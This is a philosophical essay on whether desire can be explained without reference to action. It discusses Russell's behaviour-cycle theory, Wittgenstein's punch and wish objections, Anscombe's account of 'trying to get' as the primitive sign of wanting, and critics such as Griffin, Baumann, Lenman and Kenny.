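# Whether wanting can be explained without reference to acting

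## The question and the distinctions it needs

Wanting, or desiring, is a state of mind that people ascribe to one another, mostly to explain what somebody did. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state it is. The most common view ties it to action, so that wanting something is roughly being inclined to go after it. Other views tie it to pleasure, to judgments of value, or to learning. People explain action by wanting, but can wanting be explained without already referring to action? Several philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein have argued that it cannot.

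A woman crosses the road because she wants to buy bread. If a friend asks why she crossed, "she wants to buy bread" is a complete and ordinary answer, which explains her action by her want. But if the friend asks which want this is, it is hard to answer without the words "buy bread". Buying bread is something she would do, so this answer explains her want by an action.

Each answer is harmless by itself, but the two are circular if both are used as definitions. If her crossing counts as an action because it comes from a want, and her state counts as a want because it leads to action, we haven't explained either action or wanting.

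### Wanting and its neighbours

Many philosophers, including Alvarez (2008) in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, use "want" and "desire" interchangeably. Alvarez also distinguishes a strong sense of both words from a weak one. In the strong sense, wanting is associated with pleasure and preference and contrasts with duty. In the weak sense, a person can want to go to the dentist while finding the visit repugnant. Philosophers who explain action by desire normally have the weak sense in mind. In that sense, the woman may want to cross the road even if she hates crossing it in traffic.

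Wishing is different because a person can wish for something that no action of hers could bring about, such as never having been born or pi being a rational number. The boundary between wishing and wanting is disputed, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), critics of action-based theories present these same cases as desires that no action could serve, and defenders can reply that they are only wishes. A person can hope for an outcome she cannot influence, but she must regard it as still open. The woman may hope, for example, that the baker has not sold out.

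Needing, unlike wanting, requires no mind. English blurs this difference because "want" has an older sense, "lack". Francisco (1974), in *Wants and Acts*, gives the example "The lawn wants mowing", which nobody takes to describe the lawn's state of mind. "Desire" has no such use. "The earth desires the moon" makes sense only if we present the earth as if it had a mind.

Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, rejects the separation. He argues that to want something is just to lack it and need it, so a thirsty geranium wants water in the same sense that a hungry person wants food. The obvious objection is that people want another scoop of ice cream without needing it. Hunter replies that everybody needs a little joy at times, and ice cream is one way to get it. This stretches "need" a long way, and most writers on desire distinguish needing from wanting. Still, not everyone starts by assuming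 that wanting has a special connection with acting. Hunter denies that wanting is a disposition to act, a cause of action, or even a mental state.

Intending to do something requires a more settled mind than wanting to do it. The woman might also want to sit on a bench in the sun, but decide to get the bread instead. Alvarez describes someone who feels a desire to eat but decides not to because of an operation that requires fasting. *A Refutation of Anscombe's Thesis* describes a smoker who wants to stop but does not intend to. She is so desperate that she would welcome a stroke that made her stop, but she lacks the resolve to do anything about it.

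The difference affects how widely some of the arguments apply. G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shaped much of this debate, but Gosling points out in *Desirability Characterisations* that her discussion of wanting covers only desires that lead to an action or explain one, and leaves fruitless yearnings aside. A claim that holds for the woman on her way to the bakery may not hold for someone who has wanted to see Patagonia for thirty years without doing anything about it.

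### What a want is for

A woman may want bread, want to buy bread, and want the bakery to be open. The first is a want for a thing, the second is a want to do something, and the third is a want for something to be so. Only the second has her own action as its object.

Most theorists treat all three as wants for a state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument for this through the example of Nora, who desires tea. If she would be satisfied only by drinking a cup in the near future, and not by possessing one without drinking it or by drinking one someday, then that is what she desires, and "tea" was shorthand. On the rival view, what she wants is simply tea. People do say that they want tea, and a non-human animal may want food without being able to grasp any proposition about it.

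Alvarez uses the infinitive to unite the three forms. Whatever a person wants, she wants someone or something to do something or to be a certain way. To want a thing is to want to own it, consume it or otherwise interact with it, so wanting bread becomes wanting to have it or eat it. This does not show that wanting always involves action, because Alvarez's own list includes wanting tomorrow to be sunny and wanting poverty to become history, neither of which describes anything the wanter does.

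The noun "desire" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to someone's desiring or to what she desires. In "an intense desire to see Everest", the adjective describes the desiring, while in "an unattainable desire to win an Olympic medal" it describes what is desired. Alvarez complains that philosophers know this distinction and neglect it. It matters here because "desire involves action" could mean that what people desire is always to do something, or that desiring is itself a readiness to do something. The example of wanting a sunny day refutes the first claim but not the second, since a person who wants a sunny day may still be ready to do whatever she believes would help.

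### Acting and moving

When the woman crosses the road, her legs move. One of them would also move if a doctor tapped her knee, but then she would have done nothing. English often uses the same verb for both cases, as in "she moves her leg" and "her leg moves". A *bare movement* is a change in a body or machine, described without implying that someone did something. An *action* is something an agent does. Wittgenstein asked in the *Philosophical Investigations* what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. One tempting answer is "a want". If that answer is to explain what an action is, we must be able to say what a want is without mentioning actions.

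One event can also have several descriptions. When the woman crosses the road, she wears down her heels and holds up a cyclist. She crosses intentionally, but she does not hold up the cyclist intentionally, and may not have noticed him. Philosophers say that her action is intentional *under a description*. Alvarez notes that Anscombe herself later complained about the confusion this phrase encourages, since nothing literally happens "under" a description. More plainly, the woman did some things intentionally and, by the same movements, did other things without intending them.

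"Because" also covers more than one kind of explanation. "She stumbled because the kerb was wet" gives a cause. "She crossed in order to buy bread" gives an end, and an explanation by an end is called *teleological*. Alvarez tests whether a reason gives an end by checking whether an "in order to" statement follows from it. If my reason for running was that I wanted to catch the train, it follows that I ran in order to catch the train. If my reason was that I was late, no "in order to" statement follows. By this test, "she crossed because she wanted to buy bread" gives an end. Whether it also gives a cause is one of the main disputes in the philosophy of action, and the wording alone does not settle it.

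### Four claims about wanting and acting

The statement that wanting "depends on" acting can mean at least four things:

- *The evidence thesis*: in the basic cases we find out what a creature wants from what it does.
- *The identification thesis*: we can settle which want a creature has only by describing what it does, or would do, as an action.
- *The concept thesis*: nobody can explain what wanting is without using the concept of acting.
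- *The capacity thesis*: nothing that is unable to act can want anything.

The evidence thesis is the most modest. A cat scratching at the door and a baby reaching for a spoon can't tell us what they want, so we go by what they do. Even this is open to challenge. Francisco thinks it far from obvious that animals and babies have desires, because they share no language with us in which to avow them. But if the thesis is true, wants could still be inner states that we detect through behaviour and whose nature is quite different. Doctors often recognise measles by the rash, yet a textbook can define measles as an infection without mentioning rashes.

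Suppose an observer records only the angles of the woman's joints and her position on the road. The record fits equally well whether she wants bread, wants to get into the shade or wants to avoid a neighbour. According to the identification thesis, the observer can pick out the right want only by describing her as doing something, such as going to buy bread, and no further measurement of bare movement can replace that description.

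The concept thesis could be true and the identification thesis false, or the reverse. Nobody can explain the word "poison" without mentioning harm, but a chemist can establish which poison is in a bottle even if it has harmed no one. Similarly, the concept of wanting might involve acting even though a brain scan, say, could settle which want a person had. For the reverse case, suppose that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so, and displeasure in its seeming not to be so. This definition doesn't mention action, but someone could accept it and still hold that we can tell this woman's want from others only by describing what she would do, namely buy bread. Anyone who moves from the identification thesis to the concept thesis therefore needs an argument for that step.

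The concept thesis and the capacity thesis are the pair most easily confused, but the concept thesis could be true and the capacity thesis false. Nobody can explain the word "orphan" without using the idea of a parent, yet an orphan has no living parent. Similarly, explaining what wanting is could require the idea of acting, even if some creature could want things and be unable to act. An orphan did once have parents, so the comparison best fits a creature that has lost its ability to act. The word "bachelor" is a closer comparison for a creature that never had the ability, because explaining the word requires mentioning marriage, and plenty of bachelors never marry. The reverse is also possible. Every animal with a heart may have kidneys, but biologists explain what a heart is without mentioning kidneys.

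The word "explain" adds a further complication. A locksmith who wants to know how a lock works can take it apart, and need not study how people use the word "lock". *Grammars of the Will* questions whether desire can be studied this way, since it is unclear what it would mean to examine desire itself rather than the role of the word. Timothy Schroeder, by contrast, treats desire as a natural kind and identifies it with a mechanism of reward-based learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, no one acquires the idea of a desire by being taught about reward-based learning, and Schroeder's theory implies that a creature unable by nature to move or feel could still have desires. Schroeder could therefore accept that people come to understand "want" through action and still deny the capacity thesis.

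### Who stands where

Anscombe, Melden and Thompson treat action as more basic than wanting. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". In *Free Action* (1961), Melden held that nobody can understand what a desire is without the concept of action. Michael Thompson, as Hunter classifies him, regards wanting as a form of action.

For Donald Davidson, a want is among the causes of an intentional action. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes a functionalist account on which a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, with no particular feeling required. The widely held dispositional theory is similar. Michael Smith defends a version on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017)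 call the assumption that desire is essentially motivational the main dogma of the subject, one that philosophers often presuppose but rarely defend in detail.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Smith's definition and Pettit's description of what desire does both use the word "actions". Someone who explains action by desire can therefore accept the concept thesis, at least if he doesn't also define action as movement caused by desire. Anscombe's side denies that he can do both.

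Other writers think wanting is less closely tied to acting. Francisco examined four proposed logical ties between wants and acts, including the idea that acts are criteria for wants, and concluded that all four fail. He also found little reason to call wants causes of acts. Galen Strawson separates wanting from acting most sharply, since he thinks it conceivable that creatures with no disposition to act would still want whatever would please them.

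## Russell's definition of desire by movement, and Wittgenstein's objection

To explain action by desire without circularity, one needs an account of desire that doesn't refer to action. Bertrand Russell tried to give one in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He defined a desire by the movements of an animal's body and the state of affairs in which those movements stop. If his definition works, someone could find out what a creature wanted by recording only its bare movements and their results, and both the identification thesis and the concept thesis would be false.

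### The hungry animal

Russell wanted to replace what he called the common-sense view, on which a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. On this view, "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" involve the same image of rain and differ only in the attitude. The desire is also supposed to cause both the discomfort of going without the thing and the effort to get it. Russell thought this view "radically mistaken", though he admitted that logic alone could not refute it.

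Russell's evidence came from psychoanalysis and from animals. Psychoanalysts described patients who named one aim while their behaviour served another. Russell gives the example of punishment, where we want to hurt people we hate and so come to believe that they are wicked and that pain will reform them. In such cases he trusted the outside observer over the person's own account. He also thought a bird building its first nest could not foresee the chicks it will raise. This evidence doesn't force us to give up the common-sense view. As Najjar points out in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, common sense already allows that people guess wrongly about what they want, so it can explain the same facts.

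Russell also accepted the evidence thesis, at least for animals. He called it "an easy step" from there to the conclusion that an animal's desire is nothing but a characteristic of what it does. But a sign of a state need not be the state, so Russell needs a workable definition of desire in terms of behavior to justify the step.

Suppose a fox has not eaten since yesterday. Its empty stomach causes a sensation that sets it moving. It paces, sniffs, and visits places where it has found food before. When it smells a rabbit, it chases, catches and eats it. The sensation stops, and the fox lies down. Russell calls this sequence a *behaviour-cycle*, which he defines as "a series of voluntary or reflex movements" that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it,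 normally with a period of quiet. The animal *desires* that purpose while the cycle is running, so by this definition the fox wanted to eat.

The definition does not require the fox to think of a rabbit. Desire, in Russell's phrase, is "a push, not a pull", and the push comes from discomfort. He defines discomfort without appealing to how it feels. A sensation is uncomfortable if it causes movements that tend to end it, and pleasant if it causes no movement or only movement that tends to prolong it. As *Russell and Behaviorism* (2022) notes, Russell credited these definitions to Edward Thorndike, a psychologist of animal learning whose work also influenced later theories that tie desire to learning.

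Unlike foxes, people have beliefs about what they want. For Russell, a desire is conscious when it is accompanied by a true belief about what will bring quiet, but people's beliefs about this are often false. He imagines a man whose vanity is hurt when a woman jilts him. He feels restless, decides he wants to travel, and finds the East disappointing. Then he hears that someone has jilted her, and the tropical islands delight him. On Russell's account, he had wanted revenge all along. His false belief also produced a real but secondary desire to travel, which is why he went. The definition is most attractive in cases like this, because it explains how somebody can sincerely misreport what he wants.

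By "voluntary" movements, Russell means only movements that are not purely mechanical, so the special properties of nervous tissue must help cause them. This matters because philosophers usually explain voluntary movement by what a person wants or wills, which would make it doubtful that the definition leaves action out. The requirement also excludes an animal that falls off a cliff, even though it too keeps moving until it reaches a certain place and then lies still.

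### The punch

Around 1930, in *Philosophical Remarks*, Wittgenstein described a man who wants to eat an apple but loses his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach. By a definition like Russell's, the man had wanted the punch. Wittgenstein did not name his target, but Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, has little doubt that it was Russell.

The example is compatible with most of Russell's account. Discomfort may well have started the man's movements, and they did continue until something ended them. But Russell goes wrong in the last step, where he identifies the thing desired with the result that ended the movements. A punch can end the man's search just as an apple can, even though he was searching only for the apple.

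Wittgenstein gave a gentler version of the objection in the *Blue Book*, notes that he dictated to students a few years later. People sometimes say that they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. On Russell's definition this makes no sense, because if the pear brought the quiet, the pear was what they wished for. This version is harder to answer, because a defender of Russell can protest that nobody enjoys a punch, but these people did enjoy the pear.

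Russell had used the same kind of argument against William James. James had proposed that a man's idea of his dog counts as knowledge of the dog if it leads him, through a chain of experiences, to the sight and sound of the animal. In 1913 Russell replied with a story, which Griffin retells. Russell wants to be with his dog and sets off to look for him in the next street. On the way he falls into a coal-cellar, and the dog has fallen into the same one. His idea has led him to the dog, but he did not know where the dog was. Griffin takes this to show that James needed to distinguish intended from unintended consequences. That would require a theory of desire, and Russell implied that James could hardly build one from causes and effects alone.

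Eight years later, in 1921, Russell published a theory that explained desire largely in terms of causes and effects. Griffin uses the story as a counterexample to it, changing the story so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's definition he wanted to fall into a coal-cellar. Griffin finds no good explanation for why Russell missed this, but his best guess is that Russell thought the exceptions in the definition protected it from such cases.

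### Attempts at repair

One possible defence relies on the word "tending". Searches for apples do not tend to end in punches, so perhaps the purpose of a cycle is the result that such cycles usually reach. Griffin replies that we would first have to know which cycles are searches for apples, and Russell can identify those only by their usual result. Even given the right class of cycles, the definition would be wrong about anyone who usually fails. It would imply that a police force that rarely catches criminals wants them to escape. People who try to build perpetual motion machines want to succeed, though they have never tended to. Griffin thinks the theory might at best suit stereotyped routines, such as a dog's turning in circles before it lies down. But indoors this tends to damage the carpet, and he would not attribute that purpose to his dog.

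The exception for accidents seems more promising, since Russell defined an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws causing mechanical movements, and a punch looks like one. But if the man drinks a glass of water on his way to the fruit bowl, and somebody has put an appetite suppressant in it, his search ends without any mechanical blow, and he did not want the drug either. Griffin raises a broader difficulty with the example of a man whose bottle slips from his hand. We call this an accident because we know he wanted a drink. If he had let go on purpose, the bottle would have fallen in the same way. Russell could answer that the man's nerves worked differently in the two cases, which may be true, but then an observer of his movements could no longer tell what he wanted.

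The remaining exception is interruption by a new behaviour-cycle, which Anthony Kenny argued in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963) makes the definition "wholly unusable". Griffin illustrates the problem with a person who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none, and eats an apple. A spectator would see a perfect example of someone getting an apple. We can describe it as a search for a banana that gave way to a search for an apple, but only because we know what the person wanted at the start. Kenny also claimed an infinite regress, because to identify the first cycle we must identify the one that interrupted it, and so on. Griffin thinks this too strong, since it would be enough to know where the second cycle begins, but he doesn't see how Russell could know even that. Periods of quiet are a poor guide, because animals rest in the middle of long pursuits, and busy ones go from one pursuit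 to the next without resting.

Kenny objected that if the discomfort itself revealed what a person wanted, wanting a banana would have to feel different from wanting an apple, in enough detail for the person to notice when one replaced the other. Griffin finds this unbelievable. He adds a point from the *Blue Book* that if "wanting an apple" and "wanting a banana" were names for two kinds of discomfort, learning the first phrase would not help someone understand the second. But anyone who understands "wanting an apple" and knows what a banana is also understands "wanting a banana".

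Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), is more optimistic about part of the theory. He distinguishes three things that can happen to a desire. It ceases if the person stops having it. It is satisfied if behaviour prompted by her discomfort brings her relief or pleasure. It is fulfilled if what she desired comes about. Russell can say that the object of a desire is what satisfies it. This answers the example of the punch, since the man's own efforts did not bring him relief, and it also answers the example of the drug. It does not answer the example of the pear, because the pear did satisfy the person who wished for an apple. Baumann therefore agrees with Wittgenstein that a desire is for whatever would fulfil it.

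Another repair would look at how the movements adjust instead of where they stop. The man would turn left if somebody moved the apple to the left, but he would carry on as before if somebody moved the person who is about to punch him. This separates the apple from the punch without calling anything an action. Griffin thinks that Russell would have rejected any appeal to merely possible behaviour, but others need not. So the punch refutes Russell's definition without proving that every definition in terms of movement fails. However, the repair has trouble with indirect routes. A man who wants an apple from a high branch may walk away from the tree to fetch a ladder. His path leads towards the apple only if we already count fetching the ladder as part of getting it.

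### What a wish specifies

Wittgenstein begins his discussion of wishes, in §§437–445 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, by asking how a person's present state can settle what would fulfil their wish when nothing of the kind has happened and perhaps nothing ever will. A wish, he writes, "seems already to know what will or would satisfy it", even when no such thing exists. This puzzle doesn't arise on Russell's theory, because there only experience shows what will bring quiet. Wittgenstein thinks we can say what would fulfil a wish without waiting for that experience.

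Wittgenstein compares wishes with orders. If a mother tells her son to shut the door, we don't need an experiment to find out what would count as obeying her. We describe it in the words she used, as "shutting the door". This holds even if the boy disobeys, since he then fails to shut the door, as Hacker observes of a similar case in *I should have liked to produce a good book*. In the same way, the wish for an apple is the wish that getting an apple would fulfil, and the apple does not have to be present in the wish in any form. Wittgenstein applies the same idea to expectation, writing in §445 that "it is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact". When a man sees someone aim a gun and says "I expect a bang", the bang is not already in his expectation, but he has used the words that will describe it if it comes.

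Philosophers often call the relation between a wish and its fulfilment *internal*. A relation is internal if the things it relates could not be what they are without it, as one shade of blue could not be the shade it is without being darker than some other. The relation between hunger and the food that relieves it is external, and people have to learn it by experience. According to Crane's *Wittgenstein and Intentionality* (2013), the term "internal relation" belongs to Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus*, where it described a metaphysical connection between a proposition and what it pictures, and it almost disappears from his later work. There he speaks of a rule for using words. Hacker reads these sections as an attack on the *Tractatus* for mistaking such rules for metaphysical connections. On either reading, "the wish for an apple" and "the wish that an apple would fulfil" are two descriptions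 of one wish.

In section 441, Wittgenstein adds that human nature and upbringing lead people to express wishes in certain circumstances. A child who has learned to say "I want an apple" is not predicting what will calm her down or inferring her wish from watching herself. So, he says, the question whether she knows what she wishes before she gets it does not arise. He also repeats the point he made with the punch, that an event can stop someone's wishing without fulfilling the wish.

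Baumann points out that the view that a desire is for whatever would fulfil it implies nothing about how well people know their own desires. It can therefore allow for Russell's jilted traveller, who says sincerely that he wants to see the East although his conduct suggests he wants something else. If he wanted revenge, the suffering of the woman who jilted him would fulfil that desire whether or not he admitted it.

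Wittgenstein's rule does not mention action. Rain would fulfil a wish for rain without anybody having to do anything. The comparison with orders can obscure this, since an order is always an order to do something. His remarks therefore count against identifying what is wanted with whatever ends the wanting, but they do not establish the concept thesis. They also do little to explain what a fox wants, since a fox cannot say. Anscombe's remark about trying to get is better suited to that case because it applies to animals as well as people.

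### Satisfaction, and how a state can have an object

Baumann tries to save part of Russell's theory. He notes that "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" sounds paradoxical, unless the speaker means only that she would like something more. He explains this by saying that a rational person who believes she has a desire also believes that fulfilling it would satisfy her to some degree. He agrees with Wittgenstein that desire and satisfaction are connected only externally, but holds that these two beliefs are connected internally. A drug addict who wants to stop, and who believes that the next dose will on balance dissatisfy him, is irrational by this standard.

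This claim would give Russell only limited support even if it were right, because it concerns what rational people believe about their desires rather than his definition of desire. It is also doubtful, since a woman may want her grandchildren to prosper long after her death without expecting any satisfaction from it. Baumann sometimes writes as if she need only find the outcome worth choosing. That is easier to accept, but it has little to do with the relief that sends Russell's hungry animal to sleep.

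Crane makes a different criticism of Wittgenstein. In his example, Crane expects the postman to bring his mail. Unknown to him, the local parson also works as a postman, and the parson brings it. Crane did not expect the parson, but the parson's delivery fulfils his expectation. Somebody could understand the word "expectation" perfectly and not know this, because it depends on who works for the post office. So there is more to know about what fulfils an expectation than the rule that an expectation of such-and-such is fulfilled by such-and-such. Crane concludes that we must distinguish the *content* of the expectation, which is how the person represents what would fulfil it, from its *object*, which is the event that does. He thinks the same holds for desires.

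A defender of Wittgenstein can accept the example, because the rule states a condition, that the postman bring the mail, and was never meant to identify which people are postmen. Crane does not deny the rule. His larger complaint is that it leaves unexplained how a state of mind can be about anything. If we already know that a woman wishes for bread, we can conclude from the rule that bread would fulfil her wish, but we can't use it to explain what makes her state a wish for bread rather than for cake. Crane would start from the idea that her state represents something, although he concedes that "representation" is arguably just another word for what needs explaining. Wittgenstein would not have considered the missing explanation a failure, since he held that philosophy should arrange what we already know and not build theories.

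## Anscombe: trying to get as the first sign of wanting

People and foxes both try to get what they want, though only people can say what it is. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) started from what they have in common and called trying to get the "primitive sign" of wanting. Unlike Russell, she did not try to describe trying to get as bare movement, since it is already an action.

Anscombe makes this remark while discussing practical reasoning, which is reasoning that ends in action. A farmer thinks that any farm like his could do with a Jersey cow and that Hereford market has some for sale, so he sets off for Hereford. Anscombe denies that "I want a Jersey cow" is one of his premises. His premises are about farms and cows, and a neighbour who was about to give up farming could accept them all and stay at home. The farmer's want shows in his reasoning from these premises to a journey. This leaves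 open what the want is, if it is not another thought in his reasoning.

### Moving towards a thing and knowing of it

In §36 Anscombe names two features of wanting, movement towards a thing and knowledge, or at least belief, that the thing is there. Movement alone isn't enough. In her essay *Practical Truth*, she remarks that a falling branch does not aim at the glasses it breaks. The branch moves towards them but has no knowledge of them.

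An observer could not check these two features separately. Anscombe held that we cannot describe a creature as sensing things without also describing it as acting on the differences it senses. We say that a cat can tell a bird from a leaf because it creeps up on the bird and ignores the leaf. Her account would be circular as a definition of wanting from scratch, but she was not attempting one. Buying and selling also have to be learned together, and we understand both well enough. But if we are unsure whether a creature senses anything, we can't settle the matter by first finding out whether it wants anything.

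People also want things that do not exist yet. A man may want a wife without having any particular woman in mind, so there is nobody for him to move towards or know about. For such cases, Anscombe replaces movement towards the thing with any action the person thinks will help, such as joining a dancing class, and knowledge of the thing with an idea of it.

Anscombe sets aside idle wishes, hope, and the pang of longing that someone may feel at the sight of a thing and then do nothing about. The chief mark of an idle wish is that the person does nothing to fulfil it, whether or not she could. So someone who has yearned for Patagonia for thirty years and done nothing about it does not want to go, in Anscombe's narrow sense of wanting.

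### Evidence or criterion

Perhaps only the evidence thesis follows from calling trying to get a "sign" of wanting. Elsewhere in the book Anscombe says that if we want to understand intention, we should look first at what people actually do. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, warns that this would be a poor argument if it rested only on how we find out about other people's intentions. Wanting may not depend on trying to get, just as electrons do not depend on the blips by which physicists detect them.

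Anscombe probably meant something stronger. She had been Wittgenstein's pupil, and McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, argues that he was working out most of the basic elements of her account during those years. Wittgenstein used the word *criterion* for a sign that partly fixes what a word means. In one of his examples, a man watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and says "Now I can go on." The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, but that isn't enough for understanding the series, because a formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. McGinn explains that the man's background, such as having learned algebra and used formulas like this before, gives him the right to say he can go on. If he then hesitates and gets stuck, we need not conclude that he was wrong to say so. But if people who "understood" a series never continued it, we would no longer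 know what "understand" meant.

Suppose that trying to get is a criterion of wanting in this sense. Then the link with action can survive exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has run out of them and isn't willing to go shopping. She wants a mango and is not trying to get one. A dispositional theorist will say that she would get one if it were more convenient. Someone who takes trying to get as a criterion can say instead that the word "want" has its meaning from the many cases in which people do try, and that Janet's craving is close enough to those for the word to fit. (Anscombe herself would have to say that Janet merely longs for a mango, unless she does something about it.)

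If this reading is right, the concept thesis follows, because nobody could explain wanting fully without mentioning trying to get. But it is unclear why the criterion should be trying to get rather than being pleased. A child reaches for the banana and also beams when it arrives, and adults could teach her the word "want" on either occasion. Philosophers who define desire by pleasure would choose the beaming. Anscombe's restriction does not answer them, because she picked out the wanting that interests her by its connection with doing something, and it is no surprise that explaining that kind requires mentioning action. To extend the concept thesis to longing and idle wishing, she would have to show that they depend on the practical kind, which the word "primitive" suggests but does not establish.

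One possible argument relies on the identification thesis. A longing has to be for something. It may be hard to tell a longing for bread from a longing for company by how each feels, but easy to tell them apart by what the person would do if she could. Trying to get is well suited to identifying a want, because anyone who tries to get something is trying to get a particular thing or kind of thing, and to say what she is trying to get is to say what she wants. This shows that describing someone's action is one way to settle which want she has, but not that it is the only way, which the identification thesis also requires.

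The capacity thesis gets the least support. A criterion gives a word its meaning through standard cases but allows unusual ones, perhaps including a creature that wants things but cannot act. Only the narrow sense of "want" excludes such a creature, and that sense also excludes Janet.

### The saucer of mud

Anscombe thought that people cannot want just anything they could try to get, at least if they can give reasons. She imagines someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" but doesn't want it for anything. His listener will try to find out what he sees in it, for instance whether it is a symbol of something or is delightful in some way. If he replies that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, and that he merely happens to want this, she calls his answer "fair nonsense". He needs to give a *desirability characterisation*, a description of the mud that shows what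 he sees as good about it.

Once someone has given such a description, there is no point in asking further what he wants the thing for. The good he sees in it need not be moral. In one of Anscombe's examples, a Nazi about to die wants to spend his last hour killing Jews because that befits a Nazi. He has told us what he wants it for, though we can still attack his reasoning. He can also be wrong about the good he sees. Anscombe compares the relation between wanting and the good to the relation between judging and the true, and people often judge things to be true that are not.

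Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, points out how little error this allows. On Anscombe's view, the woman on her way to the bakery may be wrong that the bread is fresh, but not that freshness is good in bread, because the feature that attracts her must really be one of the forms of good. A miser who piles up coins just to have a pile seems to be a counterexample, since he certainly wants the coins but seems wrong about what is worth having.

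Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks the example is persuasive because of its grammar. Somebody who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, and somebody who says it on a river bank with a rod wants to catch one. We fill in the missing verb without noticing, because we know what people usually do with fish. We don't know what people do with saucers of mud, so we can't tell what the speaker wants. If he says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, which is why we think him odd. Lenman concludes that Anscombe confused a want that baffles us with a statement that makes no sense. He also suggests that she may have the order backwards, and that people may call certain features desirable because human beings have stable habits of wanting things that have them.

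Lenman is right that the completed sentence makes sense, but his argument does not answer another of Anscombe's examples. A man says he wants a pin, though not for anything. We give him one, and he thanks us, puts it down and forgets about it. What reason do we have to say that he wanted a pin, and not that he wanted to see whether we would take the trouble to give him one? Spelling out the want in a full sentence doesn't help here, because he could say that he wanted someone to place a pin in his hand and still be just as indifferent to it once he had it. Anscombe grants that if he carried the pin everywhere, we might say that he really did want it.

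This example concerns what he does with the pin and has little to do with goodness. Suppose a man wades into a ditch for his mud, carries it home, guards it, and is upset when somebody spills it, but has nothing to say in its favour. Anscombe would reply that his conduct is beginning to make sense, since he evidently wants to own the mud. But we learned that from his conduct, and we still don't know what he thinks is good about owning mud. So someone could accept that wanting shows itself in trying to get and keep things, but reject the demand for a desirability characterisation.

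Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, defends a more relaxed version of the demand. He agrees that the saucer of mud is a poor example because its object is so obscure, and prefers cases in which we know what someone wants but are still puzzled. He describes an outsider who lives in a foreign community until he feels drawn to its rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. The outsider can't yet say what is good about them, but Platts holds that he already sees them as somehow desirable and has to find words for what he sees. This version is more realistic but harder to test, because it is unclear how seeing a ritual as somehow desirable differs from simply feeling drawn to it. Bernard Williams objected along these lines. According to Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, he thought it took an "extra step" to get from desiring a thing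 to thinking it good.

Gosling gives the most ordinary counterexample. A man on holiday walks round a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. Asked what is good about breakfast, he does not know what to say, because he has never thought about it. He may then think of an answer, perhaps that it keeps him going through the morning, but that is not why he set out. He has reasoned and acted without any desirability characterisation, unless "breakfast" counts as one, in which case "lunch" and "tea" must count too.

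Frey (2023) argues that, for Anscombe, two requirements on intentional action must be accepted or rejected together: that people see some good in what they do, and that they know what they are doing. If so, a follower of Anscombe can't drop the first and keep the second, which makes the breakfast example a more serious problem than it looks. This doesn't affect animals, because, as Gosling reads her, Anscombe makes the good the object only of wanting *for a reason*, not of all wanting. Otherwise rats would be a problem for her, since they appear to want to get away from cats but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, do not seem to think of anything as good.

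### A bone next Wednesday

A dog can want its bone now, but can it want now to have a bone next Wednesday? In §647 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what the natural expression of an intention is, and tells us to look at a cat stalking a bird. In §650 he says that we call a dog afraid that its master will beat it, but not afraid that he will beat it tomorrow. He asks "Why not?" but doesn't answer. Kenny and Hacker apply the idea to wanting, and hold that we can ascribe to a creature only those wants that its behaviour could express.

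The dog can show that it wants the bone by digging, whining, or refusing to let go. But it can do nothing today to show that it wants a bone for next Wednesday, rather than for now or for Thursday. A woman can show this by ordering the bone from the butcher, writing it in her diary, or saying so, and nothing in a dog's life corresponds to these acts. According to Kenny and Hacker, we have therefore given no sense to saying that the dog wants a bone for next Wednesday, so the problem is not just that we don't know whether it does.

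Someone might object that the dog, like a gagged prisoner, could have the want and be unable to express it. But the prisoner will tell us what he wanted if we remove the gag, whereas we would have to give the dog a language, or at least a calendar, and it would then have abilities that it lacked when we first ascribed the want. This is a good reply to the comparison, but it doesn't prove the general principle. A philosopher who thinks of wants as inner representations will say that the dog's brain either represents next Wednesday or it doesn't, whatever the dog can show us. To rule that out, Kenny and Hacker need the identification thesis, which the example of the dog illustrates vividly but does not independently support.

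The limit also depends on how rich a creature's behaviour is, not only on whether it can speak. Suppose a dog's owner shuts it in a bare yard every Wednesday, and the dog learns to carry a bone there on Tuesday night. It stops doing this when the owner changes the day, and it doesn't bring a bone when it finds food already in the yard. It would be unreasonable to deny that this dog wants a bone for tomorrow. But it would be wrong to say that it wants one for Wednesday, since it does nothing to distinguish Wednesday from the day after Tuesday. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is a weaker case of wanting something for the future, because young squirrels bury nuts before they have seen a winter.

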